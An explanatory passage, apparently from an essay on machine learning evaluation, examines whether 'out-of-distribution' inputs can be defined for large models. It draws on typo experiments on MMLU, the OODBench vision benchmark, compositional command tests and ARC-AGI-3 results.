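Suresh and colleagues then added typos to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell even though its written reasoning often mentioned the typos.

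These models were trained on web text, which is full of typos, so the errors cannot show that typos in general were absent from pretraining. Llama also activated more features as typos increased, but the autoencoder used to identify those features was trained on a million chatbot conversations. The extra features therefore show that the questions differed from typical chats, but not that they differed from Llama's pretraining data.

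The number of typos does not fully explain the drop in accuracy either. GPT-4o mini lost 7 percentage points with typos in 5% of the words and 13 points with typos in 75%. Perhaps a single typo in an important word is often enough to cause a wrong answer.

### Beyond what the model can do

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten vision-language models could correctly identify if an everyday photograph or street scene contained a particular common object, such as a car. Lin and colleagues call an object OOD if it has little to do with the main subject of the picture or appears in an unusual form.

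The examples were chosen with CLIP and BLIP-2, two networks that match images with text. An object qualified if its correct name matched the picture poorly or if another name matched better. Objects that met this test with only one network formed the simple group, and those that met it with both formed the hard group. The table shows the accuracy of three models on a task where guessing would give 50%.

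| Model | Ordinary | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

Because of how *OODBench* selects its examples, these drops are better evidence that the examples are difficult than that they are missing from the models' training data. CLIP and BLIP-2 can give a car a low score because it is tiny or half hidden, and such a car would be hard for other models to recognize no matter how many cars they had trained on. Lin and colleagues estimate that the examples overlap very little with the training data of open models. For closed models, they rely on the drop in accuracy itself, but any sufficiently hard test would produce one.

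Asking the models to reason step by step also changed the results. Gemini's accuracy on the hard group rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 92.0% to 78.1%. The pictures and training data were the same, so which inputs a model can handle depends partly on how the operator prompts it.

Researchers can isolate novelty more clearly by combining familiar parts in new ways. In 2018, Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks to turn commands into sequences of actions. Networks trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in commands such as "walk twice", almost always failed on "jump twice". They also did poorly when a command required more actions than any in training. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues got a large language model to solve nearly all the longer commands by prompting it to break them into parts. That model's training data could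 have included the test or similar material from the web, so the result does not show how well the model handles completely new combinations.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses new environments whose rules an AI system has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's context-management features.

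A system that abstained on every new environment would have lost few correct answers in March but most of them in September. The novelty of the environments also cannot explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores. The rise from March to September is strong evidence against treating novelty as a fixed sign of failure. It does not prove that newer models can handle any kind of novelty, because their developers may have trained them on similar tasks after the test became public.

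### Does the term still mean anything?

On one view, "out-of-distribution" has no meaning for these models until someone names a reference distribution. The formal definition in OpenOOD v1.5 already compares a new distribution with a specified one. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that a definition based on unseen categories cannot work for vision-language models, because their categories are open-ended and nobody can verify which were absent from training.

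The opposing position is that some inputs are unfamiliar in ways that matter in any deployment. Models make more errors on rare facts, and networks can fail on new combinations of familiar words. The typo experiment also shows that researchers can create text that is new to a model and measure its effects inside the network.

This evidence supports keeping the idea of unfamiliarity, but the idea still needs a reference. Even if the reference is the whole pretraining corpus, someone has to decide what counts as a match. The customer's letter is new as a sequence of words, but it may contain only common phrases and ask for a common task. Almost every long prompt would be unfamiliar if a match required the same text, and almost none would be if it required only the same subject. There is also no natural frequency below which a model stops knowing facts, so a system that abstains on rare facts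 would need a threshold chosen from the errors it makes.

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models, so the distribution can shift even when the text stays the same. For example, a confident guess may be the best response in a quiz with no penalty for mistakes but a bad one in a medical consultation. Users also adapt their prompts to a model's answers, so a reference collection from the first month of a deployment may no longer resemble its inputs a year later.

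Most operators cannot check the pretraining data, because developers of leading models rarely disclose it. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tested whether entity counts from Dolma, OLMo's public training data, could stand in for counts from the undisclosed training data of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose overlap with Dolma is unknown. Such counts can suggest which facts are rare on the web, but they cannot establish that a closed model never saw a particular fact, because its training data may include sources that the public corpus lacks.
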